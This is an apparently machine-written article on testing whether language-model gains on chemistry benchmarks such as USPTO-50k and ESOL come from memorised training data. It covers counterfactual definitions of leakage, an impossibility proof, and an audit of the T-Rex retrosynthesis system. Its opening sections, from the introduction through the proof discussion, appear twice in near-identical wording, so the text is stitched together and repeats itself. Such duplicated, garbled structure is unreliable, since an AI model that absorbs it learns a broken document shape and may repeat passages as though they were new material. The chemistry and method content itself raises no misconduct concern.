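# Testing whether language-model gains on chemistry benchmarks come from memorised training data

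## How seen training data can raise a chemistry benchmark score

A chemistry benchmark is a fixed set of molecules or reactions with known answers that researchers use to compare prediction methods. Many of these methods now use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given. Much of that training text comes from the public web and the scientific literature, where the best-known chemistry benchmarks have been available for years. A model may therefore have been trained on the test items, or even their answers. This is called data leakage or, in many papers, contamination.

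Leakage is hardest to rule out with commercial models that outsiders can use only through a company's service, because the company doesn't release the training data or weights. If a new method built on such a model beats older ones, readers can't tell from the score alone whether the method is better or the model has seen the answers.

### Molecules as text, and the benchmarks

Language models take molecules as text, most commonly in SMILES notation, which writes a structure as a line of characters. Aspirin is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, where letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms joined to close a ring. Starting from a different atom gives `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, which is also aspirin. A molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, but each string describes only one molecule. Chemists also derive an IUPAC name from the structure by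 rule. Aspirin's is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid, which reads more like ordinary language. Either form can lead a model to recall a fact it has stored about the molecule.

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to reactants that could make it. Aspirin, for example, can be made from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A program typically chooses a bond to break, completes the fragments into real molecules and returns a ranked list of proposals. Top-k accuracy is the share of test items whose correct answer is among the k highest-ranked proposals. Researchers usually require an exact match with the recorded reactants, so a different pair that would work just as well counts as a miss. A model can therefore raise its score by remembering which reactants were recorded, which it cannot work out from chemical skill alone.

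Four benchmarks matter most for what follows.

| Benchmark | What the method must predict | Size | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO-50k | The reactants for a given product | 50,016 reactions of 10 types | US patents |
| ESOL (also called Delaney) | Solubility in water, as a logarithm | 1,128 compounds | Measurement |
| Lipophilicity | How a compound divides between octanol and water at pH 7.4 | 4,200 compounds | Measurement |
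| QM7 | Atomisation energy, the energy that binds a molecule's atoms together | 6,834 small molecules in the SMILES version | Quantum-chemical calculation |

ESOL, Lipophilicity and QM7 all belong to MoleculeNet, a widely used collection whose labels are likely to be in the models' training text, according to *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026). *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence for ESOL, flagging six of seven frontier models for recalling its values. High scores on the USPTO patent reactions can mislead even without leakage. In *Rethinking NLP for Chemistry*, Ozer, Gutowski and colleagues (2025) found that the USPTO data omit many basic transformations, and that models trained only on these data do badly on simple, pharmaceutically relevant reactions despite high scores.

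One way to use a language model on these benchmarks is to give it a molecule and take its reply as the prediction. In *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested five models this way on eight tasks, with 100 test items per task. GPT-4 and its contemporaries rivalled or beat some older methods at classifying molecular properties, but on USPTO-50k their retrosynthesis accuracy was about 40% below that of Chemformer, a specialised model.

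A language model can also write text that another model uses to make the prediction. In *T-Rex*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT describe each target molecule and fed the descriptions to a retrosynthesis network. Researchers who use this method can keep test reactions out of the network's training set, but they cannot control what ChatGPT was trained on before it described the test molecules.

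### Routes from the training data to the score

The simplest way is verbatim recall, in which the model exactly reproduces a number that appeared in its training data next to the same SMILES string or name as in the prompt. This does not help with molecules that were not in that data.

When a language model only writes text for a downstream network, that text can contain the answer. A description of a target molecule might name the reactants listed in the patent, or reveal something smaller, such as the type of reaction. The downstream network then has less to predict. Poor performance as a predictor, like GPT-4's on retrosynthesis in 2023, does little to rule this out, because a model that cannot produce the full set of reactants on request may still include a useful part of it in a description.

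Approximate recall is harder to detect than exact recall. A model may remember that a compound is nearly insoluble without remembering the exact value, or it may have learned to associate a molecular fragment with the values of the benchmark compounds that contain it. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* that a test for exact matches cannot rule out either possibility.

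A model can also recognise the dataset. A column heading, a unit or the values of a few solved examples may be enough for it to identify ESOL and recall the range and typical value of the answers. That improves its guesses even for molecules whose values it never stored.

A model can also score higher because of prior chemical knowledge, the general chemistry it picks up in training. For example, long carbon chains make a molecule less soluble in water, and hydroxyl groups make it more soluble. A model that has learned this will beat one that hasn't on ESOL, even if it has never seen ESOL. Most researchers would count this gain as legitimate, since the knowledge also applies to new molecules and is much of the reason for using a language model.

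The line between this knowledge and leakage is disputed, partly because the evidence rarely separates them. Busch and colleagues asked nine models to predict property values with no solved examples in the prompt. The largest models' answers correlated with the measured ESOL solubilities at about 0.85 to 0.90, while for QM7 the correlation was near zero for every model but one. They took the figures as a sign of how common the dataset "or the general underlying property" was in the training text. But benchmark designers need to distinguish a model that has read ESOL from one that has only read a lot about solubility. The same paper first attributes a sharp fall in performance on Lipophilicity, seen once the prompts hid the chemistry, to reliance on pre-trained knowledge, and later treats it as a sign of "contamination or shallow heuristics".

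Whether a model's prior knowledge is a problem depends partly on what a researcher is claiming. If the claim is that the model can learn a new relationship from the examples in its prompt, anything it already knew about solubility confounds the test, even if that knowledge didn't come from seeing the test molecules. If the claim is that chemists can rely on the predictions, general knowledge is useful and only knowledge tied to the test molecules is a problem. Even then, Busch and colleagues concede in their later work on stated uncertainty that approximate knowledge of a value cannot be distinguished from chemical knowledge, so it remains unclear how well the accuracy carries over to less familiar compounds.

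In 2023, Zhao, Edwards and Ji made an early attempt to distinguish memorised knowledge from understanding in *What a Scientific Language Model Knows and Doesn’t Know about Chemistry*. They called knowledge "memorized" if the model repeats specific facts from training, and "understanding" if it lets the model assess molecules it was not trained on. They tested the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Galactica, a language model for science, by varying the prompt. Galactica's training data presented computed properties in tables. When the prompt copied that table format, the model's typical error on log P, a measure of lipophilicity, was 1.54 for 100 randomly chosen compounds. The error was 3.37 with a plain question and 2.10 with five solved examples. On another set of compounds, shortening the label "XLogP3-AA Log P" to "Log P" inside the table raised the error by half.

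Zhao and colleagues interpret this brittleness as a sign of memorisation. It is suggestive, but a small model can be sensitive to format for other reasons, and one of the paper's own comparisons is evidence against this interpretation. They expected the first 100 entries of PubChem, a public database of compounds, to be familiar to the model, yet errors were mostly lower on the random compounds. They could not check the training corpus and acknowledged that brittleness was only a proxy. They also had no version of Galactica that had never seen the molecules to use for comparison.

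### The gain that would vanish

That missing model supplies the definition. Suppose a method built on language model $f$ beats a baseline by a gain $G(f)$ on a test set $T$. Now imagine $f_{-T}$, the same model trained in the same way on the same text, minus every copy of the test items and their answers. The part of the gain due to data leakage is

$$L = G(f) - G(f_{-T}).$$

If $L$ is zero, the whole gain would remain without leakage, and if $L$ equals $G(f)$, none of it would. Leakage counts in full towards the gain when the baseline uses no language model, but some of it may cancel out when the baseline uses the same one.

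The idea has a precedent in Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, who defined memorisation for a single training document $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)].$$

Here $A(S)$ is the model trained on a random subset $S$ of the documents, and $M$ is its accuracy at predicting the text of $x$. The formula takes the average accuracy of models that trained on $x$ and subtracts the average accuracy of models that did not. To estimate it, the researchers trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Using terms from psychology, they explained that a model should have semantic memory of general facts and grammar without episodic memory of particular documents. Prior chemical knowledge roughly corresponds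 to semantic memory, and recall of a benchmark table to episodic memory.

In their results, documents with many near-copies scored low, because deleting one copy changes little when the others remain. Two almost identical templated notices about stock options scored about 0.036, compared with 0.65 for an unusual news text in capitals. Copies of ESOL are in many repositories and papers, so removing only one file would make the leakage look negligible. $L$ is therefore defined with every copy removed.

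It also settles, in principle, the dispute over prior knowledge. Any performance that remains when the test items are removed from training is legitimate, and any that is lost is leakage, including a general sense of solubility that the model could have got only from those compounds. But nobody outside the company can train $f_{-T}$. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes the same difficulty in terms of causal inference, where a model's performance on an item it trained on, had it not trained on that item, is a counterfactual that nobody observes.

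### Why the score on seen items cannot settle it

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) prove in *The Memorization Problem* that, without further assumptions, no way of questioning the model can make up for the missing $f_{-T}$. Their paper is about economic forecasting, where researchers ask a model to "forecast" a past quarter using only what was known at the time, although its training text includes what happened next. The researchers want the answer that a model trained only on the earlier text would give, but they observe the answer of the fully trained model, perhaps under an instruction to ignore later events.

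The proof compares two possible worlds. In a chemistry version, a model trained on ESOL returns the published value, −2.1, for a test compound. In one world, the same model trained without ESOL would also have answered −2.1, having worked it out from the structure. In the other, it would have answered −4.0. The actual model, the prompt and the reply are the same in both worlds, which differ only in a model that nobody trained, so no observation of the actual model can distinguish them. Under the mild assumption that some setting of the model's parameters would produce each possible answer, the observed reply is compatible with any answer the model might have given without ESOL. Further prompts do not help, even if the researcher chooses each one based on the previous reply. Fine-tuning the model to forget ESOL does not help either, because an outside observer cannot tell whether it has forgotten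 the data or is concealing it.

The result is this strong because the proof assumes nothing about how the trained model relates to the same model trained without the benchmark compounds. A chemist could fairly object that removing 1,128 compounds from an enormous corpus would not make the model's answers arbitrary. I think the objection is right, but it relies on an assumption from outside the score. The theorem shows that any check for leakage needs such an assumption, and readers should know which one a check uses. For example, a check might assume that a model recalling a value reproduces its exact digits, or that a model cannot have read a value published after its training ended.

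## How seen training data can raise a chemistry benchmark score

A chemistry benchmark is a fixed set of molecules or reactions with known answers that researchers use to compare prediction methods. Many of those methods now use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Much of that text comes from the public web and the scientific literature, where the best-known chemistry benchmarks have been available for years. A model may therefore have been trained on the test molecules, or even the answers. This is called data leakage, or contamination in many papers.

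Leakage is hardest to rule out with a commercial model that outsiders can use only through a company's service and whose training data and weights the company keeps private. If a new method built on such a model beats older ones, outsiders can't tell from the score whether the method is better or the answers were in the model's training data.

### Molecules as text, and the benchmarks

Language models need molecules written as text, and the most common notation is SMILES, which represents a structure as a line of characters. Aspirin is `CC(=O)OC1=CC=CC=C1C(=O)O`, where letters stand for atoms, parentheses enclose branches, and the paired digits mark the two atoms that join to close a ring. Starting from a different atom gives `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`, which is also aspirin. A molecule can have many valid SMILES strings, each of which describes only that molecule. Chemists also use IUPAC names,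 which are built from the structure by systematic rules and read more like ordinary language. Aspirin's is 2-acetyloxybenzoic acid. If a model has stored a fact about a molecule, either form can prompt the model to recall it.

Retrosynthesis means working backwards from a target molecule to reactants that could make it. Aspirin, for example, can be made from salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. A program typically chooses a bond to break, completes the fragments into real molecules and returns a ranked list of proposals. Top-k accuracy is the share of test items whose correct answer is among the k highest-ranked proposals. Researchers usually count a proposal as correct only if it exactly matches the recorded reactants, so a different pair that would work just as well counts as a miss. A model that has memorised the recorded reactants can therefore score higher than an equally skilled model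 that has not seen them.

Four benchmarks matter most for what follows.

| Benchmark | What the method must predict | Size | Origin of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO-50k | The reactants for a given product | 50,016 reactions of 10 types | US patents |
| ESOL (also called Delaney) | Solubility in water, as a logarithm | 1,128 compounds | Measurement |
| Lipophilicity | How a compound divides between octanol and water at pH 7.4 | 4,200 compounds | Measurement |
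| QM7 | Atomisation energy, the energy that binds a molecule's atoms together | 6,834 small molecules in a SMILES version | Quantum-chemical calculation |

ESOL, Lipophilicity and QM7 all belong to MoleculeNet, a widely used collection whose labels are likely to be in the models' training text, according to *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026). Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence for ESOL in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, which flagged six of seven frontier models for recalling its values. A high score on the USPTO patent reactions can mislead even when nothing has leaked. Ozer, Gutowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking NLP for Chemistry* that the USPTO data omits many basic transformations, and that models trained only on this data do badly on simple, pharmaceutically relevant reactions despite high scores.

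One way to use a language model on these benchmarks is to give it a molecule and take its reply as the prediction. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested five models this way in *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?*, using eight tasks with 100 test items each. The GPT models rivalled or beat some older methods at classifying molecular properties, but their retrosynthesis accuracy on USPTO-50k was 40% lower than that of Chemformer, a specialised model.

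Alternatively, the language model can write text that another model uses to make the prediction. In *T-Rex*, for example, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT describe each target molecule and fed the descriptions to a retrosynthesis network. Researchers who work this way can keep test reactions out of the network's training set, but they cannot control what data ChatGPT was trained on.

### Routes from the training data to the score

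Verbatim recall is the simplest way for seen training data to raise a score. The training data lists a molecule's SMILES string or name next to a number, and when the prompt contains the same string, the model reproduces the number exactly. This doesn't help the model with molecules whose values weren't in the training data.

When the language model only writes text for a downstream network, that text can contain the answer. A description of a target molecule might name the reactants in the patent, or reveal something smaller, such as the type of reaction. The downstream network then has less to work out. Poor results as a predictor, like GPT-4's on retrosynthesis in 2023, do little to rule this out, because a model that cannot produce the full set of reactants on request may still include a useful part of it in a description.

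Approximate recall is harder to detect. A model may remember that a compound is nearly insoluble without remembering the exact value, or it may have learned to associate a molecular fragment with the values of the benchmark compounds that contain it. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* that their test for exact matches excludes neither possibility.

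A model can also recognise the dataset. A column heading, a unit or the values in a few solved examples may be enough for it to identify the solubility dataset ESOL and recall the range and typical value of the answers. That improves its guesses even for molecules whose values it never memorised.

Prior chemical knowledge, the general chemistry that a model learns in training, can also raise a score. For example, long carbon chains make a molecule less soluble in water, and hydroxyl groups make it more soluble. A model that has learned this will do better on the solubility benchmark ESOL than a model without this knowledge, even if it has never seen ESOL. This gain is usually legitimate, because the knowledge also applies to new molecules and is much of the reason for using a language model.

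Researchers disagree about where general chemical knowledge ends and leakage begins, partly because the evidence rarely separates them. In their study of in-context prediction, Busch and colleagues asked nine models for property values with no solved examples in the prompt. The largest models' answers correlated with the measured ESOL solubilities at about 0.85 to 0.90, while for QM7 the correlation was near zero for every model but one. They took the figures as a sign of how common the dataset "or the general underlying property" was in the training text. That interpretation doesn't distinguish a model that has read a lot about solubility from one that has read ESOL, a difference that matters greatly to a benchmark designer. The same paper attributes a sharp fall in performance on Lipophilicity, once the prompts hid the chemistry, to reliance on pre-trained knowledge, but later describes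 it as a sign of "contamination or shallow heuristics".

Whether a model's prior knowledge undermines a result depends partly on what the researcher is claiming. If the claim is that the model can learn a new relationship from the examples in its prompt, anything it already knew about solubility confounds the test, including general chemistry. If the claim is that chemists can rely on the predictions, general knowledge helps, and only knowledge tied to the test molecules is a problem. Even then, the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. In their later work on stated uncertainty, Busch and colleagues concede that they cannot distinguish approximate knowledge of a value from chemical knowledge, so they cannot tell how well the accuracy carries over to less familiar compounds.

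In 2023, Zhao, Edwards and Ji made an early attempt to distinguish memorised knowledge from understanding in *What a Scientific Language Model Knows and Doesn’t Know about Chemistry*. They called knowledge "memorized" if the model repeats specific facts from training, and "understanding" if it lets the model assess molecules it has not seen. They tested a small version of Galactica, a language model for science, by varying the prompt. Galactica's training data presented computed properties in tables. When the prompt copied that table format, the model's typical error on log P, a measure of lipophilicity, was 1.54 for 100 randomly chosen compounds. The error was 3.37 with a plain question and 2.10 with a prompt that included five solved examples. On another set of compounds, shortening the label "XLogP3-AA Log P" to "Log P" inside the table raised the error by half.

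Zhao and colleagues interpret this brittleness as a sign of memorisation. It is suggestive, but a small model can be sensitive to prompt format for other reasons, and one of their own comparisons does not support memorisation. The model had probably seen the first 100 entries of PubChem, a public database of compounds, yet its errors were lower on the random compounds in every prompt format. The researchers had no access to the training corpus and were open about using brittleness as a proxy. They also had no version of Galactica that had never seen the molecules to use for comparison.

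### The gain that would vanish

That missing model supplies the definition. Suppose a method built on language model $f$ beats a baseline by a gain $G(f)$ on a test set $T$. Now imagine $f_{-T}$, the same model trained in the same way on the same text, minus every copy of the test items and their answers. The part of the gain due to data leakage is

$$L = G(f) - G(f_{-T}).$$

The whole gain would have remained without leakage if $L$ is zero, and none of it would if $L$ equals $G(f)$. Leakage counts in full towards the gain when the baseline uses no language model, but some of it may cancel out when the baseline uses the same one.

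The idea has a precedent in Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, who defined memorisation for a single training document $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S),x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S),x)].$$

$A(S)$ is the model trained on a random subset $S$ of the documents, and $M$ is its accuracy at predicting the text of $x$. The formula takes the average accuracy of models that trained on $x$ and subtracts the average accuracy of models that did not. To estimate this difference, they trained 400 small models for each of three text collections, each model on a random quarter of about two million documents. Borrowing a distinction from psychology, they explained that a model should have semantic memory of general facts and grammar without episodic memory of particular events. Prior chemical knowledge differs from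 recall of a benchmark table in much the same way.

They found that documents with many near-copies scored low, because deleting one copy changes little when the others remain. Two nearly identical templated notices about stock options scored about 0.036, while an unusual news text in capitals scored 0.65. A popular chemistry benchmark such as ESOL also exists in many copies, so removing only one could make the leakage look negligible. $L$ is therefore defined with every copy removed.

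Comparison with $f_{-T}$, the model trained without the test items, also settles in principle which prior knowledge is legitimate. Any knowledge the model loses when those items are removed counts as leakage, including a general sense of solubility that it could have learned only from those compounds, and the rest is legitimate. But nobody outside the company can train $f_{-T}$. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes the same difficulty in terms of causal inference, where a model's performance on an item it trained on, had it not trained on that item, is a counterfactual that nobody observes.

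### Why the score on seen items cannot settle it

*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) proves that, without further assumptions, no amount of questioning the model can make up for the missing $f_{-T}$. The paper is about economic forecasting, where researchers ask a model to "forecast" a past quarter using only the information available at the time, although its training text includes what happened next. They want the answer that a model trained only on the earlier text would give, but they observe the answer of the fully trained model, perhaps under an instruction to ignore later events.

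The proof compares two cases that nobody can tell apart by observing the model. Suppose a model trained on ESOL returns −2.1, the published value, for a test compound. In the first case, the same model trained without ESOL would also have answered −2.1, from the structure alone. In the second, it would have answered −4.0. The actual model, the prompt and the reply are the same in both cases, which differ only in how a model that nobody trained would have answered. The proof needs one mild assumption, that for every possible answer, some setting of the model's parameters would produce it. More prompts do not help, even if the researcher chooses each one based on the last reply. Fine-tuning the model to forget the data does not help either, because nobody can tell from outside whether it has forgotten the data or is concealing it.

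The result is this strong because the proof assumes nothing about how the trained model relates to the same model trained without the benchmark compounds. A chemist could fairly object that removing 1,128 compounds from an enormous corpus would not change the model's answers arbitrarily. But that objection relies on an assumption that does not come from the score, as every check for leakage must. A check might assume that a model recalling a value reproduces its exact digits, or that a model cannot have read a value published after its training ended.

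Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether quarterly growth in US output exceeded 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before the pretended cutoff and 98.0% after it, but its accuracy was 40% for quarters beyond its real training cutoff. When they removed names, dates and numbers from an Ethan Allen earnings call, GPT-4o still identified the furniture maker and the correct quarter. They conclude from such cases that a test for memorisation gives only a lower bound, and the same applies in chemistry. The test can prove that a model has the knowledge but can't prove that it lacks it, because the prompt may have failed to bring it out.

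Fresh data avoid the problem if there are enough of them. With 100 unseen items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a leakage effect of that size would be indistinguishable from noise. Other economists are more hopeful about managing the problem. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework, recommends careful choice of model and research design. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) aims to diagnose the bias rather than remove it.

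The analogy with forecasting is limited because an economist wants to withhold everything after a date, whereas a chemist wants to withhold only the test items and keep the rest of chemistry. Also, nobody can derive the exact closing level of a stock index from general principles, so near-perfect answers show that the model is recalling them. Solubility can be roughly predicted from structure, so a good score on ESOL is much weaker evidence of recall.

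### Duplicates that a researcher can count

Researchers can more easily check for overlap between their own training and test sets, because they have both lists. The standard tool is the InChIKey, a short code that software computes from a molecule's structure. Its first 14 characters depend only on which atoms connect to which, so they are the same for any two SMILES strings that represent the same molecule. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026), a study of molecule discovery, describes training sets of 2.5, 10 and 50 million molecules that use this code to exclude every test molecule. Stricter versions also exclude close relatives, at three thresholds of structural similarity, and a direct-leakage version of the same size, which includes test molecules, provides an upper bound. Researchers who train the network themselves can come close to measuring $L$ by comparing the versions.

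Busch and colleagues applied the same code to the examples in their prompts and removed any molecule that matched a test molecule. For lipophilicity, this left 4,042 of 4,050 candidates. This step guarantees that no prompt contains the answer under another spelling, but it doesn't affect what was in the seven commercial models' training data.

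## Searching the generated text for the answer

When a language model writes text for another network to use, anyone who has that text can check it for data leakage, even if the model's training data are secret. The obvious check is a mention audit, which means searching the text for the names or structures of the correct answers. Liu and colleagues ran one on T-Rex, their retrosynthesis system of January 2024, and found very little. But ChatGPT writes text at two points in T-Rex, and the search probably covered only one of them.

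### How T-Rex uses ChatGPT

T-Rex, an early system of its kind, works in four steps and uses a ChatGPT model from March 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. T-Rex reached 52.3% top-1 accuracy on USPTO-50k, well below the 66.1% of the reasoning model in *RetroDFM-R* (2025).

1. ChatGPT writes the product text. Its prompt contains the target's IUPAC name, taken from PubChem, and asks about the molecule's structure, function and uses. The prompt also asks for the most plausible type of reaction for the final step of the synthesis, with reasons.
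2. A graph network, which treats the molecule as atoms joined by bonds, combines the structure with a numerical summary of the product text. It gives each bond a probability of being the reaction centre, the bond to break. A component from an older system called G2Gs then completes the fragments, usually two, into candidate reactants.
3. ChatGPT writes the candidate text. For each of the three best candidate pairs, a new prompt names the product and both proposed reactants and asks for a description of each.
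4. A second network, the re-ranker, reads the candidate text along with the reactants' graphs and scores each pair. The pair with the highest score becomes T-Rex's first answer.

### What the search found

Liu and colleagues report that 3% of the texts mentioned one reactant by name and 0.1% mentioned both. No text contained the SMILES of any reactant. When they deleted the names, performance fell slightly. From these results and a comparison with another text-writing model, they concluded that T-Rex's improvement comes mainly from the text and not from leakage.

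If the search caught every mention, and every mention turned a wrong prediction into a right one, the 3% figure would explain about 3 percentage points of top-1 accuracy, while T-Rex beats G2Gs by 8.6 points. The absence of SMILES strings is weaker evidence, because both prompts gave ChatGPT IUPAC names, so it was unlikely to write SMILES anyway.

### A wrong route that passes the search

One of the paper's examples is 3-bromo-4-phenylmethoxyphenol. In the recorded reaction, bromomethylbenzene reacts with 2-bromobenzene-1,4-diol, a benzene ring with a bromine atom and two hydroxyl groups. The bromomethylbenzene attaches to one of the hydroxyl groups and forms an ether.

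ChatGPT proposed a different route, which brominates benzene to make 1,3-dibromobenzene, reduces that with zinc to get 3-bromophenol, and then treats the 3-bromophenol with an alcohol and an acid catalyst. The zinc step cannot work as described, because phenol contains oxygen and nothing in that step supplies any. ChatGPT also gave a melting point of 212–214 °C, where Liu and colleagues cite 72–73 °C, and placed two different groups on the same ring carbon. The molecular formula it gave, C10H9BrO, is three carbons and one oxygen short.

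The text has too many errors to be a copy of the patent, and it names neither recorded reactant, so it passes the audit. It could still help the network in ways the search doesn't detect. The 3-bromophenol in ChatGPT's route differs from one of the true reactants only by a missing hydroxyl group, and the last step makes an ether, as the recorded reaction does. Liu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gives useful information about local structure but struggles with more detailed information.

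### How to run a sound audit

An audit should start by recording which generated texts it covers and which prompt produced each one. It should separately count the texts whose prompts already name a reactant, because finding that name in the text shows only that the model repeated it.

The list of answers then needs synonyms. PubChem's name for one reactant above is bromomethylbenzene, but most chemists call it benzyl bromide, and some write BnBr. The other reactant, 2-bromobenzene-1,4-diol, is also called bromohydroquinone. A search for the PubChem names alone would miss a text that gives away the whole answer by recommending benzyl bromide and bromohydroquinone.

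No list of synonyms is complete, so it's better to compare structures. Software can extract each chemical name from the text, convert it to a structure with the open-source parser OPSIN, and compare that structure with the recorded reactants. *NISPO* (Runcie, Imrie and Deane, 2026) cites OPSIN's original publication as reporting 99.8% precision and 98.7–99.2% recall. The NISPO program generates IUPAC names that usually differ from PubChem's, but OPSIN converted them back to the right molecule for 98.1% of 103 million compounds, so comparing structures can match names that look very different.

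SMILES strings also need to be standardised before they are compared. *ConRetroBert* (2026) notes that raw string matching isn't enough for reaction datasets, because two entries for the same reaction can list the reactants in different orders. The researchers compared reactions in a standardised form and removed 5,722 from a large patent collection because they overlapped with the USPTO-50k validation and test reactions.

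Structure matching can also miss answers. OPSIN is built for systematic names, so abbreviations and trade names still need a dictionary, and a phrase such as "a benzyl halide" doesn't identify a single molecule. Language models and people also get names wrong. Runcie and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-5 translated only 43.5% of SMILES strings into correct IUPAC names, and the T-Rex paper gives its example product a second name, 4-(benzyloxy)-2-bromophenol, which belongs to a different isomer. An audit should therefore count near misses, such as isomers of the true reactant. It should also match whole names, because a plain search for "phenol" would match "3-bromo-4-phenylmethoxyphenol".

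Some reactants turn up so often in chemical writing that they will match by accident. To measure this, the researcher can check each text against the reactants of a different test reaction, ideally one of the same type with a product of similar size. If $m$ is the mention rate with the correct reactants and $m_0$ is the rate with the mismatched ones, the quantity of interest is

$$m - m_0.$$

A mention rate of 3% shows that the texts contain information about their own reactions if the mismatched rate is 0.1%, but it is weak evidence if the mismatched rate is 2.9%. *MolP2SBench* (2026) tests whether a model can complete a partly hidden molecule from its physical properties, and includes matched cases with shuffled properties as a similar control.

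Even a large difference doesn't prove leakage, because a good chemist would also name many of the right reactants. For example, given a USPTO-50k test molecule with an amine linking two ring systems, the reasoning model in *RetroDFM-R* picked the carbon–nitrogen bond as a classic place to cut. It then named 6-aminoquinazolin-4-one and 2,5-dimethoxybenzaldehyde as likely precursors, along with a reaction that joins them. Its written argument relies only on the molecule's structure. Mention rates should rise as models get better at chemistry, even without leakage, so a high rate from a strong model would be harder to interpret than the same rate from the 2023 ChatGPT.

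Finally, the search needs a positive control, which is text known to contain answers. Patent paragraphs would serve well because they use the names that working chemists use. Qian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive Chemistry Augmented with Text Retrieval*, gave a retrosynthesis network three retrieved patent paragraphs with each product. Top-1 accuracy rose from 45.9% to 59.5%, then fell to 47.7% once they removed the paragraphs that described the test reactions. When the network was given only the text and not the product's structure, removing those paragraphs reduced its accuracy from 23.0% to 9.0%. If the search finds few reactants in paragraphs that describe the test reactions, it is missing mentions, and a low count on ChatGPT's text would be weak evidence that the answers are absent.

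Liu and colleagues don't say whether they searched for synonyms or matched names by structure, and they report no chance rate or positive control. They also don't say how many texts they searched or, most importantly, at which step ChatGPT wrote them.

### Which text the search covered

The published accuracies on USPTO-50k, with no reaction type given, show where T-Rex's gain comes from.

| System | Top-1 | Top-3 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
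|---|---|---|---|---|
| G2Gs, no text | 43.7% | 67.6% | 76.9% | 83.1% |
| G2Gs with product text | 44.1% | 70.5% | 78.4% | 85.2% |
| T-Rex, with product and candidate text | 52.3% | 73.5% | 78.5% | 85.2% |

The true reactants are among the top three candidates for 70.5% of products. Each product has three candidate prompts, so about 23.5% of the prompts name the full set of true reactants. ChatGPT tends to repeat the names it receives, and in all three published examples it opens by naming the product. The candidate prompt also tells it to begin each description with "The molecule is ...". One would therefore expect close to a quarter of the candidate texts to contain both true names, but in the audit only 0.1% did.

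The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues audited only the product text. The prompts and accuracies suggest this, but the paper doesn't confirm it. They might instead have searched all the text and ignored names that the prompt had supplied, but that audit would also reveal little about the candidate text.

The product text raises top-1 accuracy by only 0.4 points, and adding the re-ranking stage raises it by another 8.2. On the second dataset, USPTO-MIT, the corresponding gains are 0.3 and 11.8 points. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the product text lowered top-1 accuracy, from 17.1% to 16.6% in one direction and from 23.3% to 19.9% in the other. The full system still beat plain G2Gs in both directions.

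The 0.4 points do understate the product text somewhat, because it also puts more true pairs in the top three, where the re-ranker can find them. Liu and colleagues give enough detail to estimate this effect. The re-ranker kept 87.3% of the true pairs that were already in first place, and promoted 52.3% of those in second or third place. Together these rates reproduce T-Rex's score:

$$0.441 \times 0.873 + (0.705 - 0.441) \times 0.523 \approx 0.523.$$

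Replacing 0.441 and 0.705 with plain G2Gs' scores of 0.437 and 0.676 gives about 50.6%. If the re-ranker worked equally well on those candidates, the product text would account for fewer than 2 of the 8.6 points.

Most of the rest depends on the candidate text. Without text, the re-ranker reached only 45.3%, 7 points below the full system. The candidate text therefore probably matters more than the text that had the reassuring audit result, but it has not been audited.

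Naming the candidates in the prompt doesn't leak the answer, because the graph network proposed them without access to the answer and ChatGPT receives the true pair and the false pairs in the same format. Any leak would have to come from what ChatGPT then writes about them.

### What a search for names misses

If ChatGPT's training data included a patent in which two molecules react to give the product, it might describe that pair more favourably, with more confidence or detail, than a pair that never appeared together in the data. The re-ranker trains on descriptions of both true and false pairs, so it could learn to associate such wording with the right answer. Searching for the reactants' names would not reveal this, because the text for every candidate pair contains that pair's names.

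The published results are consistent with this but don't demonstrate it. Using only the text, without graphs, the re-ranker reached 43.4%, whereas choosing one of the three candidates at random would give 23.5%. The candidate text clearly helps to pick out the true pair, but the names in it also encode the structures, and a network could learn from names alone which reactants look plausible. A re-ranker that reads only the names, without ChatGPT's sentences around them, would be the natural comparison, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

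A name search also misses hints at the type of reaction, such as "made by reductive amination", which the product prompt is explicitly written to elicit. Knowing the reaction type raises scores considerably on USPTO-50k. When Liu and colleagues gave the systems the recorded type, G2Gs's score rose from 43.7% to 62.5% and T-Rex's from 52.3% to 63.0%, which cut T-Rex's lead from 8.6 points to 0.5. A drop like this would be expected if the text had mostly been helping T-Rex work out the reaction type.

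T-Rex's results when trained on USPTO-MIT and tested on USPTO-50k fit the same explanation. G2Gs got 3.28% of reductions right and T-Rex got 44.8%. Reductions make up 9.38% of the test reactions, so they account for about 3.9 points of T-Rex's 6.7-point lead. Knowing that the last step is a reduction helps a lot, since the reactant is then often the product with one group in a more oxidised form.

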